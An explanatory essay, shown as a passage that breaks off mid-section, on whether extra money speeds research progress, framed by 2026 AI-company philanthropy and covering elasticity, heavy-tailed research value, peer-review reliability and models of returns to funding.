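# Does more money make research progress faster?

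## What would it mean for money to speed up research?

Governments, companies and charities fund research to get useful results that would otherwise come later or never. A common argument holds that more money, at least in large sums, does not bring those results sooner, because a few research questions account for most of the value and extra money mostly buys work on the rest. Whether this is right is a question in the economics of science, and it applies to cancer and fusion research as much as to newer fields. In 2026 it also became a practical problem for a group of charities and donors whose wealth comes from two artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

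### The new money

The largest single holding belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The stake has almost certainly grown since. OpenAI put the Foundation's share of the company at about 26% in October 2025, excluding the extra rights, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, values the company at $1.25 trillion. Twenty-six per cent of that would be $325 billion, though the percentage is probably somewhat lower by now because every sale of new shares dilutes the existing holders.

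Anthropic's charitable money comes from the company, its co-founders and its employees. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The initial 5% was worth $75 billion when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Roughly half of the employees take part in a scheme under which the company matches their donations, and Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, adds that early hires could get three dollars in matching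 funds for every dollar they gave.

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the estimate of annual giving from AI wealth that most people in this debate now use. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), she added up three holdings at May 2026 valuations: about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, for a total of $370 billion. She assumed the owners would want to spend 10% a year, which gives $37 billion. If valuations doubled and donors aimed for 15%, the figure would be roughly $100 billion. For comparison, all charitable giving in the United States is about $600 billion a year.

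She calls this napkin math, and the inputs have since changed. Her method now gives about $54 billion a year, with the OpenAI Foundation at $325 billion, the founders at $112 billion and the employees' holdings scaled up in line with Anthropic's share price. That excludes the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist when she wrote. The result depends heavily on two share prices, and it estimates what donors intend to spend, which may differ from what they will spend.

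Only part of the money will go to research. Anthropic keeps its work on AI safety and its applied biomedical research inside the company, saying that both also have commercial value. It mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses of the Fund, with workers who lose out to AI as the main example of such a group. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the problems AI brings. This is the closest thing so far to a funding pool, a large sum set aside for research on a subject, but much of it could go to other things. The Foundation's plan for its first full year of grants, at least $1 billion, also covers jobs and community programmes.

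Little of the wealth can yet be spent, either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, so the OpenAI Foundation cannot yet sell its shares on an exchange. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Grants have also been small relative to the holdings. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of the value of its stake at the end of that year. Its giving has since sped up. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

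People who work in philanthropy disagree about what will happen when the rest arrives. In its introduction to *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the magazine Asterisk expects money to come faster than anyone can currently absorb it. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". By contrast, the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes a July 2026 post arguing that donors can spend $50 billion a year effectively, and another proposing that some of the money go to new vaccines for diseases of the world's poorest people. Ransohoff thinks a charitable sector that already hands out $600 billion could take another $50 billion without much trouble, but she doubts that there are $50 billion worth of projects these particular donors would want.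 For comparison, she notes that $50 billion is 333 times the yearly budget of the Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre in California.

### Three things "faster" can mean

A funder who asks for faster progress may want more output, more value, or a particular result sooner. People can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Output is what a field produces that can be counted, such as papers, patents, trained staff and finished experiments. Money buys output fairly directly. In most fields, paying for ten more researchers will lead to more papers. Value is how much the results contribute to the funder's goal, which is much harder to measure, since one paper may change medical practice while a thousand others add almost nothing. For a funder with a goal, progress means getting results that matter for that goal, so a rise in output is at best indirect evidence of progress.

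Suppose a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, and researchers on their present budgets would have it ready in 2040. A donor whose money brings it forward to 2037 saves 300,000 lives, not every life the treatment will ever save, because it would have arrived in 2040 anyway. If the money instead doubles the number of papers on the disease but the decisive trial still ends in 2040, no patient is better off. Conversely, funding a second team with a different compound might bring a treatment to everybody three years sooner while producing very few papers.

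For some goals, a result is valuable only if it arrives by a certain date. A vaccine has to arrive before the epidemic ends, and a method for keeping an AI system under control has to be finished before people start using the system. A funder with such a deadline should care much more about what a field can produce in time than about how much it produces in total.

### Average return, marginal return and elasticity

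A hypothetical field spends $100 million a year and produces results worth $500 million, an average return of $5 per dollar. When its budget doubles, the value of its results rises to $600 million, and the average return falls to $3 per dollar. The marginal return, which is the extra value that the next unit of money produces, is more informative. The second $100 million added $100 million in value, so its marginal return was $1 per dollar. A donor who expected a new gift to match the field's original average would have overestimated its return by a factor of five.

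What matters to a donor is how the marginal return compares with the return from the best other use of the same money. A marginal return below the average is not by itself a reason to stop giving. If the second $100 million had brought in $200 million, it would have been well spent, even though its return would have been far below the field's past returns.

Elasticity puts the same relation in percentages, which makes it possible to compare fields of different size. It is the percentage change in output that goes with a one per cent change in an input, here money. (Economists use "output" in this definition for whatever they choose to measure, whether papers or value.) An elasticity of 1 is what "a matching increase" means taken literally: ten times the money, ten times the result. If the elasticity stays the same at every level of spending, the relation is

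V = A × M^ε

where V is the value produced, M the money, ε the elasticity and A a constant that depends on the field. In the invented field, doubling M raised V by a fifth, which makes ε about 0.26. Ten times the original money would then multiply the value by 10^0.26, or about 1.8.

Under this formula, the marginal return always equals the elasticity times the average return. The first dollar beyond the original $100 million therefore brings in about $1.30 (0.26 × 5), and the last dollar of the second $100 million brings in about 78 cents (0.26 × 3). The $1 figure above is the average over the second $100 million.

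Elasticity also gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a result would arrive with more money. If a result needs a fixed amount of useful work, and ten times the money makes that work go 1.8 times as fast, a wait of ten years shrinks to about five and a half. This assumes that the work can be divided up and done in any order. More money can't shorten a clinical trial that must follow patients for three years, for example. An elasticity measured on papers also can't simply replace one measured on value, because the extra papers may be worth less than the earlier ones.

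### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few cases are so large that they make up much of the total. Many quantities, including city sizes and personal fortunes, are distributed this way. Height isn't, since the tallest of a hundred adults accounts for little more than one per cent of their combined height.

Suppose a hundred research projects cost the same amount. Ninety turn out to be worth 1 each, nine are worth 20 each, and one is worth 730. Their total value is 1,000. The best project accounts for 73% of that, and the best ten account for 91%. The average project is worth 10, but nine out of ten projects are worth only a tenth of that. Someone who looked at only a handful of them would probably conclude that the programme was a failure.

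These are ex post values, or values after the fact. A funder has to rely on ex ante value, which is the value a project can reasonably be expected to have before anyone has done it. If experts can pick out the future 730 beforehand, the ex ante values are about as unequal as the ex post ones. If they cannot, all hundred projects have an ex ante value of 10, however unequal they turn out to be.

### The argument, and the case against it

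The argument that more money will not bring a matching increase in progress has three steps.

1. A few research questions carry most of the value in a field.
2. Those questions already have people working on them, or they need people who are scarce, or nobody can recognise them in advance.
3. So extra money goes to lesser work, and progress rises by much less than funding does.

The first two steps are claims about the world, and the third is meant to follow from them. The argument depends largely on the second, which consists of three claims joined by "or", each with a different result for the money. If the best questions already have funding, a new donor either pays for something that someone else would have paid for or funds a less promising question. If the right researchers or grantmakers (the people who find, judge and shape projects for a funder) are scarce, the money may do little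 more than raise their salaries or move them between employers. If nobody can recognise the best questions, the funder spreads money over whatever looks plausible, most of which will turn out to be ordinary.

A defender of the argument can apply it to any field that fits at least one of these descriptions. For example, mathematicians may all agree on which open problem matters most, yet none of them may have an idea of how to attack it. The argument can also hold even if extra money achieves something, as it would with an elasticity of 0.26.

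The opposing view accepts the first step but draws the opposite conclusion. If rare large successes carry most of the value, the number of chances a field gets at one matters most. Suppose a funder cannot tell the hundred projects apart. If it pays for ten, it has a one in ten chance of including the 730, and if it pays for twenty, the chance is two in ten. The second ten were as good a bet as the first, even though most of them came to little, because a funder cannot try for a large success without also funding projects that fail. A failed project loses no more than it cost, while a success may gain many times that.

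Defenders of this view also have answers to the other two points. A team already working on an important question may fail or take a long time, and a second team with a different method adds another chance of answering it. A shortage of researchers can ease over time, because fellowships train newcomers and better pay draws able people from other fields, so this year's shortage may be gone in ten years. Calling some work "lesser" assumes that someone has ranked the work correctly. If the rankings are poor, the next great result may well come from a project that only a larger budget would fund.

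If a field suddenly gets much more money, the first view implies that papers and salaries should rise while major results arrive at about the old rate. The second implies that major results should become more frequent, after some delay, roughly in proportion to the number of serious attempts. It is hard to tell which view is right, because even if the second were entirely right, a funder who went from ten blind choices to twenty would still miss the one great project among a hundred four times out of five.

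## How unequal is the value of research, and can it be seen in advance?

Both sides of the dispute accept that a few results account for most of the value in a field. Nobody has a good direct measure of what a discovery is worth, so researchers have counted papers, citations and drug sales instead. The inequality they find ranges from moderate to extreme, depending on which they count.

### Papers and citations

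The oldest counts are of papers per author. Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, found that the share of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley studied 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and found that their output fitted a differently shaped curve. Sornette and Zajdenweber cite both counts in *Economic returns of research* as background to their work on what research earns.

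A count of papers measures only output. Citations come closer to measuring value, since a citation is at least some sign that another researcher found the paper relevant. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), an informal review of the academic literature, calculates the share of all citations that go to the most successful scientists.

| What was counted | Among whom | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
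|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, 1958–2008, split between co-authors | Scientists with roughly above-average citations of this kind | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| Papers in *Nature*, 1958–2008, split between co-authors | Scientists with the equivalent of at least one sole-authored paper there | 38% | 14% | 5.3% |
| Citations over a whole career | Physicists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
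| Papers over a whole career | Physicists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% | 0.59% |

All these shares come from curves fitted to the data, so the figures for the very top are partly extrapolated. The shares also depend on who is in the sample. Daniel and Todd suspect that inequality is usually greater within more select groups, which would fit the higher figures for *Nature*.

Citations are much more unequal than performance in ordinary jobs. A physicist who ranks above 99% of other physicists has about 7.5 times as many citations as the median physicist, whereas a cook at the same rank produces about 1.7 times as much as the median cook. But the top 1% of physicists hold only 7% of the citations, far less than the 73% of the value held by one project out of a hundred in the invented programme. Start-ups are closer to that example, since the top 1% of those backed by the American investor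 Y Combinator account for more than 80% of the group's total market value.

### Lognormal and Pareto tails

Two mathematical curves compete to describe data like these. In a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, the share of cases worth more than x is

P(value > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest value and α is the tail exponent. The smaller α is, the more the largest cases dominate. If α is 2, only a quarter as many cases exceed $2 billion as exceed $1 billion. If α is 2/3, 63% as many do. Once α falls to 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average, which means in practice that the average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because ever larger cases turn up.

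In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce this distribution, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Because the factors multiply, modest differences in each can produce large differences in results. Suppose a paper's value is the product of six things, such as a sound idea, technical skill, persistence and clear writing. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will write papers worth 1.5^6, or about eleven, times as much. A Pareto tail can arise when success leads to more success, for example when people find a paper because others have cited it, and then cite it too.

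Lognormal and Pareto curves look almost the same over the range that most samples cover. For example, if one paper in ten has at least 3.6 times the median citations and one in a hundred has at least 10.2 times, a lognormal and a Pareto tail with an α of about 2.2 both fit. For the best paper in a thousand, the lognormal gives 22 times the median and the Pareto 29 times, a difference that could easily go undetected in a sample of a few thousand papers. For the best in 100,000, the lognormal gives 71 times and the Pareto 235 times. The curves differ clearly only where there are hardly any data, and these rare cases matter most to anyone hoping for a breakthrough. The choice of curve also affects how returns should change as a budget grows.

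### Drugs and films

The most extreme exponent for research comes from medicines. Henry Grabowski and John Vernon estimated the present value of each new drug and sorted them into ten groups, from most to least valuable. Sornette, in *Economy of Scales in R&D with Block-Busters*, interprets their figures as a Pareto tail with an α of about 2/3. With that exponent, the best-selling drug accounts on average for about a third of all sales, however many drugs are on the list.

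This is weak evidence for such a precise number. Sornette's reading of the figures is unpublished, and ten group averages contain little information about the few largest products. The economist F. M. Scherer found an exponent below 0.5 for drug sales in 1965, which would make the tail even heavier. But in 1998 he subtracted production and marketing costs from sales and found a thinner tail that did not fit a power law. Sornette objects that subtracting a fixed cost bends the curve even if sales do follow a power law. He is right about drugs that earn little more than they cost, but a fixed cost makes almost no difference to the biggest sellers, so his objection doesn't settle the shape of the tail there. Sales are also an imperfect measure of what a drug is worth to patients, since a cheap vaccine may save more lives than an expensive medicine that outsells it.

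Sornette and Zajdenweber could not find usable records of the economic returns of research in general, so they used film revenues as a stand-in. They argue that films, like research, need talent, hard work, patience, investment and luck. In 1993, the top film, *Jurassic Park*, took in $868 million, the second, *The Fugitive*, $349 million, and the hundredth about $23 million. From 1977 to 1994, the exponent for the most successful films was about 1.5.

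That result is about cinema, where a studio collects most of a film's theatre income within a year, whereas a discovery may benefit people for decades without earning its discoverer anything. The estimate also rests on only twenty or so films in most years, which leaves an error of about 25% in each year's exponent. The choice of sample matters a lot too. In their figures for singers, the exponent is about 1 for everyone with a gold record but about 2.7 for the hundred most successful performers. One can believe that research returns have a heavy tail without relying on the figure of 1.5.

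### Separating the question, the person and luck

All these measurements describe finished work, but the argument against extra money starts with a claim about the value of research questions. Papers could differ greatly in value even if every question in a field were equally important, because some researchers were much better than others or because luck decided which experiments worked. Measuring finished papers also leaves out unanswered questions, one of which may be the most valuable in the field.

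Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, separated some of these causes. They began with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals and kept the 2,887 whose records covered at least twenty years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it had ten years after publication.

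They found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper they published. Physicists tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first twenty years of their career, but only because they write most of their papers then.

This looks like pure luck, so the researchers tested a model in which every paper draws its impact from the same pool and physicists differ only in how many papers they write. It failed. The most-cited papers came from people whose other papers also did well, which the model could not explain. A second model fitted much better:

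impact = Q × p

Here Q is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, while p is drawn at random for each paper. Both are roughly lognormal. The variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, and because the logarithms add, the total for a single paper is 1.14. The random draw therefore accounts for about 82% of the differences between individual papers, but it largely averages out over a career. For a physicist with 28 papers, about the median in the model, chance adds only 0.93/28, or 0.03, to the variance of the average logarithm. Q then explains roughly 86% of the differences between people in average impact.

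The number p, which Sinatra and colleagues call the potential of a randomly selected project, covers everything that varies between papers by the same scientist, including the question, the timing and whether the experiment happened to work. Q covers everything that stays constant, which may include access to a good laboratory as well as the scientist's ability. A physicist who regularly picks better questions than her colleagues would also have a higher Q. The importance of the question therefore affects both p and Q, so the model cannot show how unequal questions are. Finding that out would require many cases in which several comparable teams had worked on the same question.

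*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the model also fits careers outside science, and that any work in a career is equally likely to be its greatest success. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) shows that people have periods in which their work does unusually well, which a constant Q does not capture.

Scientists seem to copy about 80% of their citations from other papers, judging by misprints that spread from one reference list to the next. According to *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), an improved model of random copying could also explain why some scientists write one highly cited paper after another. If so, some of what looks like ability may be luck magnified by copying.

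### Predicting which people will succeed

If Q stays constant, a funder can estimate it from a scientist's early papers. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it from the first twenty papers of physicists who went on to write at least a hundred. They then predicted each physicist's h-index, the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each. After forty papers, the actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of the physicists. Calibrated margins of that width would normally include about 95%, so the forecasts were useful but their margins were too narrow.

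Forecasts of the h-index make research look more predictable than it is, because the index includes papers the forecaster has already seen. Daniel and Todd point out that citations to existing papers are probably easier to forecast than the success of future papers, which are what a funder pays for. They still conclude that expected performance in science is itself heavy-tailed. Past citations predict later citations and prizes in several disciplines. In mathematics, scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, also predict later work. Each extra point is associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations, so ten extra points would go with about 55% more citations.

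For most other kinds of work, Daniel and Todd found correlations but little evidence about the shape of the distribution. A test score, for example, can predict performance without showing that anyone's expected performance is ten times the average. They still guess that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work whose results can reach many people, but their research left them slightly less confident of this. In his summary for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd writes that such differences are often underappreciated but also often oversold.

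Most of the scientific evidence concerns people who already have a long record. The physicists in the main sample had all stayed in research for at least twenty years, so it excludes the many who left early. A funder choosing among new graduates has much less evidence to use.

### Predicting which projects will succeed

Most of the evidence on how well funders choose between proposals comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its panels of scientists give each application a percentile score, with 0 the best. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with the results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for the field, the year, and the applicant's publications, experience and employer, they found that a score about ten points worse was associated with 7%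 fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents, and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV, and it helped them most in predicting the rare great successes.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced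 no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let the NIH choose among them by lottery.

Both findings can be true. In the reanalysis, each percentile point corresponded to about 9.6 citations, so a ten-point gap corresponded to 96. The average grant in Li and Agha's full data received 291. Better-scored grants therefore produced noticeably more citations on average, but individual grants varied so much that the score was a poor guide to any one of them. A funder making thousands of grants should care about this difference, but one making five will probably never notice it. The 96 is probably too high, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award. Citation rates rose over the period while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations for reasons unrelated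 to the reviewers' judgement.

Neither analysis covers the applications that the NIH turned down, and reviewers appear to be better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones. Part of this gap exists because only a narrow range of scores counted as fundable, so a small difference of opinion could change whether a strong application qualified.

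Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about quality, in either the scores or the written comments. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

Discussion doesn't necessarily fix this. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes related work that measured agreement on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels on the same applications was −0.05, so the conclusions still depended on which panel reviewed an application.

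The largest study of agreement gives a somewhat better picture. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. For a single review it was as low as 0.18 at one funder and as high as 0.29 at another. Averaging several reviews helps, according to the formula

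R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of reviewers. With three to five reviewers per application, the average scores reached 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need between eight and fourteen reviewers per application.

A rich funder could pay for fourteen reviewers, which would remove much of the randomness in the scores but not the errors that reviewers share. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to pass them over. Li and Agha's results suggest that reviewers don't miss the great successes altogether, but those results cover only proposals that the NIH funded.

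### How much of the inequality is visible beforehand

The model of physicists' careers allows a rough estimate. Suppose a funder knew every physicist's Q exactly but knew nothing about their next projects, and suppose all physicists wrote the same number of papers. Using the variances reported by Sinatra and colleagues, the tenth of physicists with the highest Q would receive 21% of all citations, while the most cited tenth of papers would receive about 42%. Funding the top tenth of physicists would thus yield about twice as many citations as spreading the same money at random. Funding the top tenth of papers would yield about four times as many, but they can be identified only afterwards. For the top 1%, the figures are about three times for physicists and ten times for papers.

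Good reviewers can add to this, perhaps another 15% for each ten percentile points if the NIH results apply elsewhere. But no funder knows Q exactly, and newcomers have no record to estimate it from. Drug sales are more unequal than citations. If the real value of research is too, choosing research in hindsight would outperform choosing it in advance by a wider margin, unless experts can also predict value better than they predict citations.

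It is therefore possible to some extent to recognise the best work in advance when researchers have a record, but almost impossible when choosing among proposals that are all good. These studies score people and proposals, so we still don't know whether experts can tell which questions matter most. They could be better or worse at judging questions.

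## Does a heavy tail by itself make extra money less effective?

A heavy tail does not by itself make extra money less effective. Returns fall when funders pay for the best projects first, because each later project is then worse. A funder who cannot tell good projects from bad ones in effect picks at random, so the hundredth project funded is worth as much on average as the first.

### The same thousand projects, chosen in two ways

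Suppose researchers could carry out 1,000 projects in a field, all at the same cost. The values of the projects follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent α of 1.5, the figure for successful films. The share of projects worth more than x is then 1/x^1.5, so about 1,000/x^1.5 projects exceed x. Setting that number equal to k and solving for x gives the approximate value of the project at rank k:

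value at rank k ≈ (1,000 / k)^(2/3)

The best project is worth about 100, the tenth 22, the hundredth 4.6 and the last 1. The average of a Pareto distribution is α/(α − 1) times its minimum, which is 3 here.

If a funder can't tell which projects are better and picks at random, ten projects have a total expected value of 30 and a hundred have a total expected value of 300. Ten times the money brings ten times the expected value, even though about two thirds of the projects are worth less than 2.

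Under best-first selection, a funder knows what every project is worth and funds the most valuable ones first. The ten best projects are worth about 410 in total and the hundred best about 1,150, so ten times the money brings only 2.8 times the value.

The informed funder's returns fall faster, but its total is still far higher at both budgets. The 90 extra projects add about 740 for the informed funder, compared with 270 under random selection. The next project on the ranked list remains better than a random one until about rank 190. Past that point, extra money adds more under random selection, and if both funders paid for the whole list, their totals would be the same.

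The rank formula describes a typical list, but occasionally a list contains a project worth many hundreds. Including those cases raises the average best-first totals to about 640 for ten projects and 1,390 for a hundred, so the total for a hundred is 2.2 times the total for ten.

Adding up the values from the top gives a general rule. For α above 1, the total value of the n best projects grows roughly as

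n^(1 − 1/α)

so the elasticity is 1 − 1/α. With an α of 1.5 that is one third, and on a long enough list each further tenfold increase in the budget multiplies the value by about 10^(1/3), or 2.15. With an α of 3 the multiple is 4.6, and with an α of 1.1 it is only 1.2. If α is 2/3, as Sornette estimated for drugs, the ten best projects are worth so much that the next ninety add just 21%. A heavier tail does make extra money less effective, then, provided that the funder can see the ranking and follows it.

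### Funders who know something

Real funders fall between these two cases, and the inequality that matters for falling returns is the part they can see beforehand.

The model of physicists' careers by Sinatra and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. A funder who knew every physicist's Q exactly and expanded support from the top 1% to the top 10% would get about 6.6 times as many citations for ten times the money, an elasticity of about 0.8. A funder who could choose individual papers with hindsight would start with more than three times as many citations, but expanding from the top 1% of papers to the top 10% would multiply them by only four, an elasticity of about 0.6. Both elasticities are for citations, and both assume that a grant buys the same amount of work from everyone.

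If nobody can recognise the best questions in advance, a funder may get low returns on every dollar, but that is no reason for returns to fall as it spends more.

Earlier funders' choices matter more. If they have already paid for the 100 best projects, the next hundred are worth about 360, less than a third of what the first hundred brought. But if they chose at random, about 90 of the 100 best projects are still available, and a well-informed new funder could choose a hundred projects worth roughly 1,080. So whether the best work already has funding depends on how well earlier funders judged projects.

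### When only the best result counts

In these examples the values of the projects add up, but in research they often don't. For example, patients with a disease may need only one good treatment, and the second-best may add almost nothing once the best one exists.

Charles Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after K independent attempts, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of values. New records therefore become rare at the same rate in every field, but fields differ in how far a new record exceeds the old one.

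The best of N projects is typically worth about the value that one project in N exceeds. For a Pareto tail, the share of projects worth more than x is x^(−α), so N × x^(−α) = 1, which gives x = N^(1/α). For an exponential tail, that share is e^(−x), so N × e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln N.

| Distribution of project values | The best of N grows roughly as | Typical best of 1,000, compared with the best of 100 |
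|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(ln N) | 1.3 times |
| Exponential | ln N | 1.5 times |
| Lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm | e^√(2 ln N) | 2.1 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | N^(2/3) | 4.6 times |
| Pareto, α = 2/3 | N^(3/2) | 32 times |

In this case, a heavier tail makes extra money more effective, the opposite of what happens under best-first selection. With an α of 1.5, ten times the money still brings less than ten times the value, but that is because the other 999 results are wasted. A thinner tail would make the shortfall larger.

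Economists use the same reasoning to explain long-run growth. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) presents a model in which researchers sample possible production techniques, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances. As Jones explains, only the best technique counts in this model, so with a Pareto tail, if the number of attempts grows at a steady rate, productivity grows steadily at 1/α times that rate. If attempts grow by 3% a year and α is 1.5, productivity grows by 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth in attempts raises productivity by a fixed amount each year, so the percentage growth rate shrinks towards zero.

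Jones shows that thin tails don't have to lead to this slowdown. New ideas often combine old ones, and if a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. With an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is N × ln 2. Ten times as many ingredients therefore make the best recipe about ten times as good.

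But somebody has to find out which recipes work. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion combinations, and Jones assumes that researchers learn the value of all of them. He reports that the economist George Akerlof once asked whether most combinations weren't useless, like chicken ice cream.

As evidence for his version, Jones notes that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of large, valuable new ideas, whereas thin tails imply a growing flow of small ones. The evidence is at best suggestive, because patents and papers measure output rather than value.

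The shape of the tail also affects how many projects a funder should pay for before settling on one result. Suppose a charity can afford 100 units of spending. Each research project costs one unit, and the charity uses whatever is left to put the best result into practice. If it funds N projects with a Pareto tail, the good it does is proportional to

(100 − N) × N^(1/α)

This is largest when research takes a share 1/(1 + α) of the budget. The charity should fund 25 projects if α is 3 and 40 if α is 1.5. With an exponential tail, the best number is about 24. If the budget grows to 1,000 units, the Pareto shares stay the same, while the exponential share falls from 24% to 16%. So a heavier tail is a reason to fund more research, and the case for research does not weaken as the charity gets richer. This calculation assumes that the charity does not already have anything good to spend money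 on. If it already has an excellent treatment, research is worthwhile only if there is a reasonable chance of finding a better one.

### Can returns increase?

When α is below 1, the largest result dominates the total, so both grow as N^(1/α). Sornette concludes that the typical total grows faster than the number of projects. With an α of 2/3, ten times as many projects produce roughly 32 times the value, and the typical return per project more than triples. When α is above 1, he finds that the total is proportional to N.

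These results are for projects that nobody has ranked. With an α of 2/3, random selection gives 32 times the value, but best-first selection gives only 1.21 times.

Sornette points out an apparent paradox in his result. If two drug companies of the same size merge, the formula gives the new company typical sales 2.8 times those of either old one. But the merger creates no new drugs, so its sales must be the sum of the two. The explanation is that in any given year one of the two companies probably owns the biggest seller and has a lucky year, while the other has an ordinary one. The merged company owns the biggest seller whichever of the two it would have belonged to. So society gains when the total number of projects goes up, but not when one foundation pays for a hundred projects instead of two foundations paying for fifty each.

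Sornette leaves out the level of investment, the organisation of the work, spillovers between projects and any effect of a company's size on how it does research. His mathematics also requires sales without an upper limit. No drug can earn more than the world spends on health, and any upper limit gives the distribution a finite average. The expected value per project is then the same in a small programme as in a large one. A large programme has a better chance of coming close to that average, because a small one will usually miss the rare successes that make up much of it.

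This is easy to mistake for a real advantage of size. Gómez-Liévano, Vysotsky and Lobo (2018), in *The Urban Wage Premium*, studied a similar problem in wages. Workers in larger cities earn more, and economists usually explain this by saying that productive people move there or that cities make people more productive. The three researchers drew every city's wages at random from the same lognormal distribution, so neither explanation could apply. When the distribution was unequal enough, average wages still rose with city size, because larger cities were more likely to include somebody with an enormous wage.

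By their approximate rule, the illusion appears when the sample is smaller than

e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of wages. If σ is 4, that is about 3,000 people. If σ is 3, it is 90. For citations to physics papers, using the variance in the model by Sinatra and colleagues, it is about two papers, so the problem hardly arises there. It could easily arise in a comparison of funders by the value of their few dozen projects, if that value is much more unequal than citations. The rule is not a sharp boundary, and in the simulations the illusion set in at a somewhat lower σ than the rule implied.

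Real data can also show an artificial advantage of size. Gómez-Liévano and colleagues tested for one in more than six million Colombian wages from over 500 municipalities. They shuffled the workers between cities at random while keeping each city's size the same. This removes any real effect of place, so any advantage that remains is an illusion. In random samples of 1% of the workers or fewer, the advantage of larger places in the real data and the artificial one were both about 7%, and the researchers could not tell them apart statistically. Shuffling projects between research funders in the same way could test whether large funders really get more per dollar.

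### Logarithmic returns

The best-known rule for how returns fall in a research field is that each doubling of total resources adds the same amount of value. Economists call these logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in essays for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, derived the rule from a model of a field with many separate problems. He makes four assumptions:

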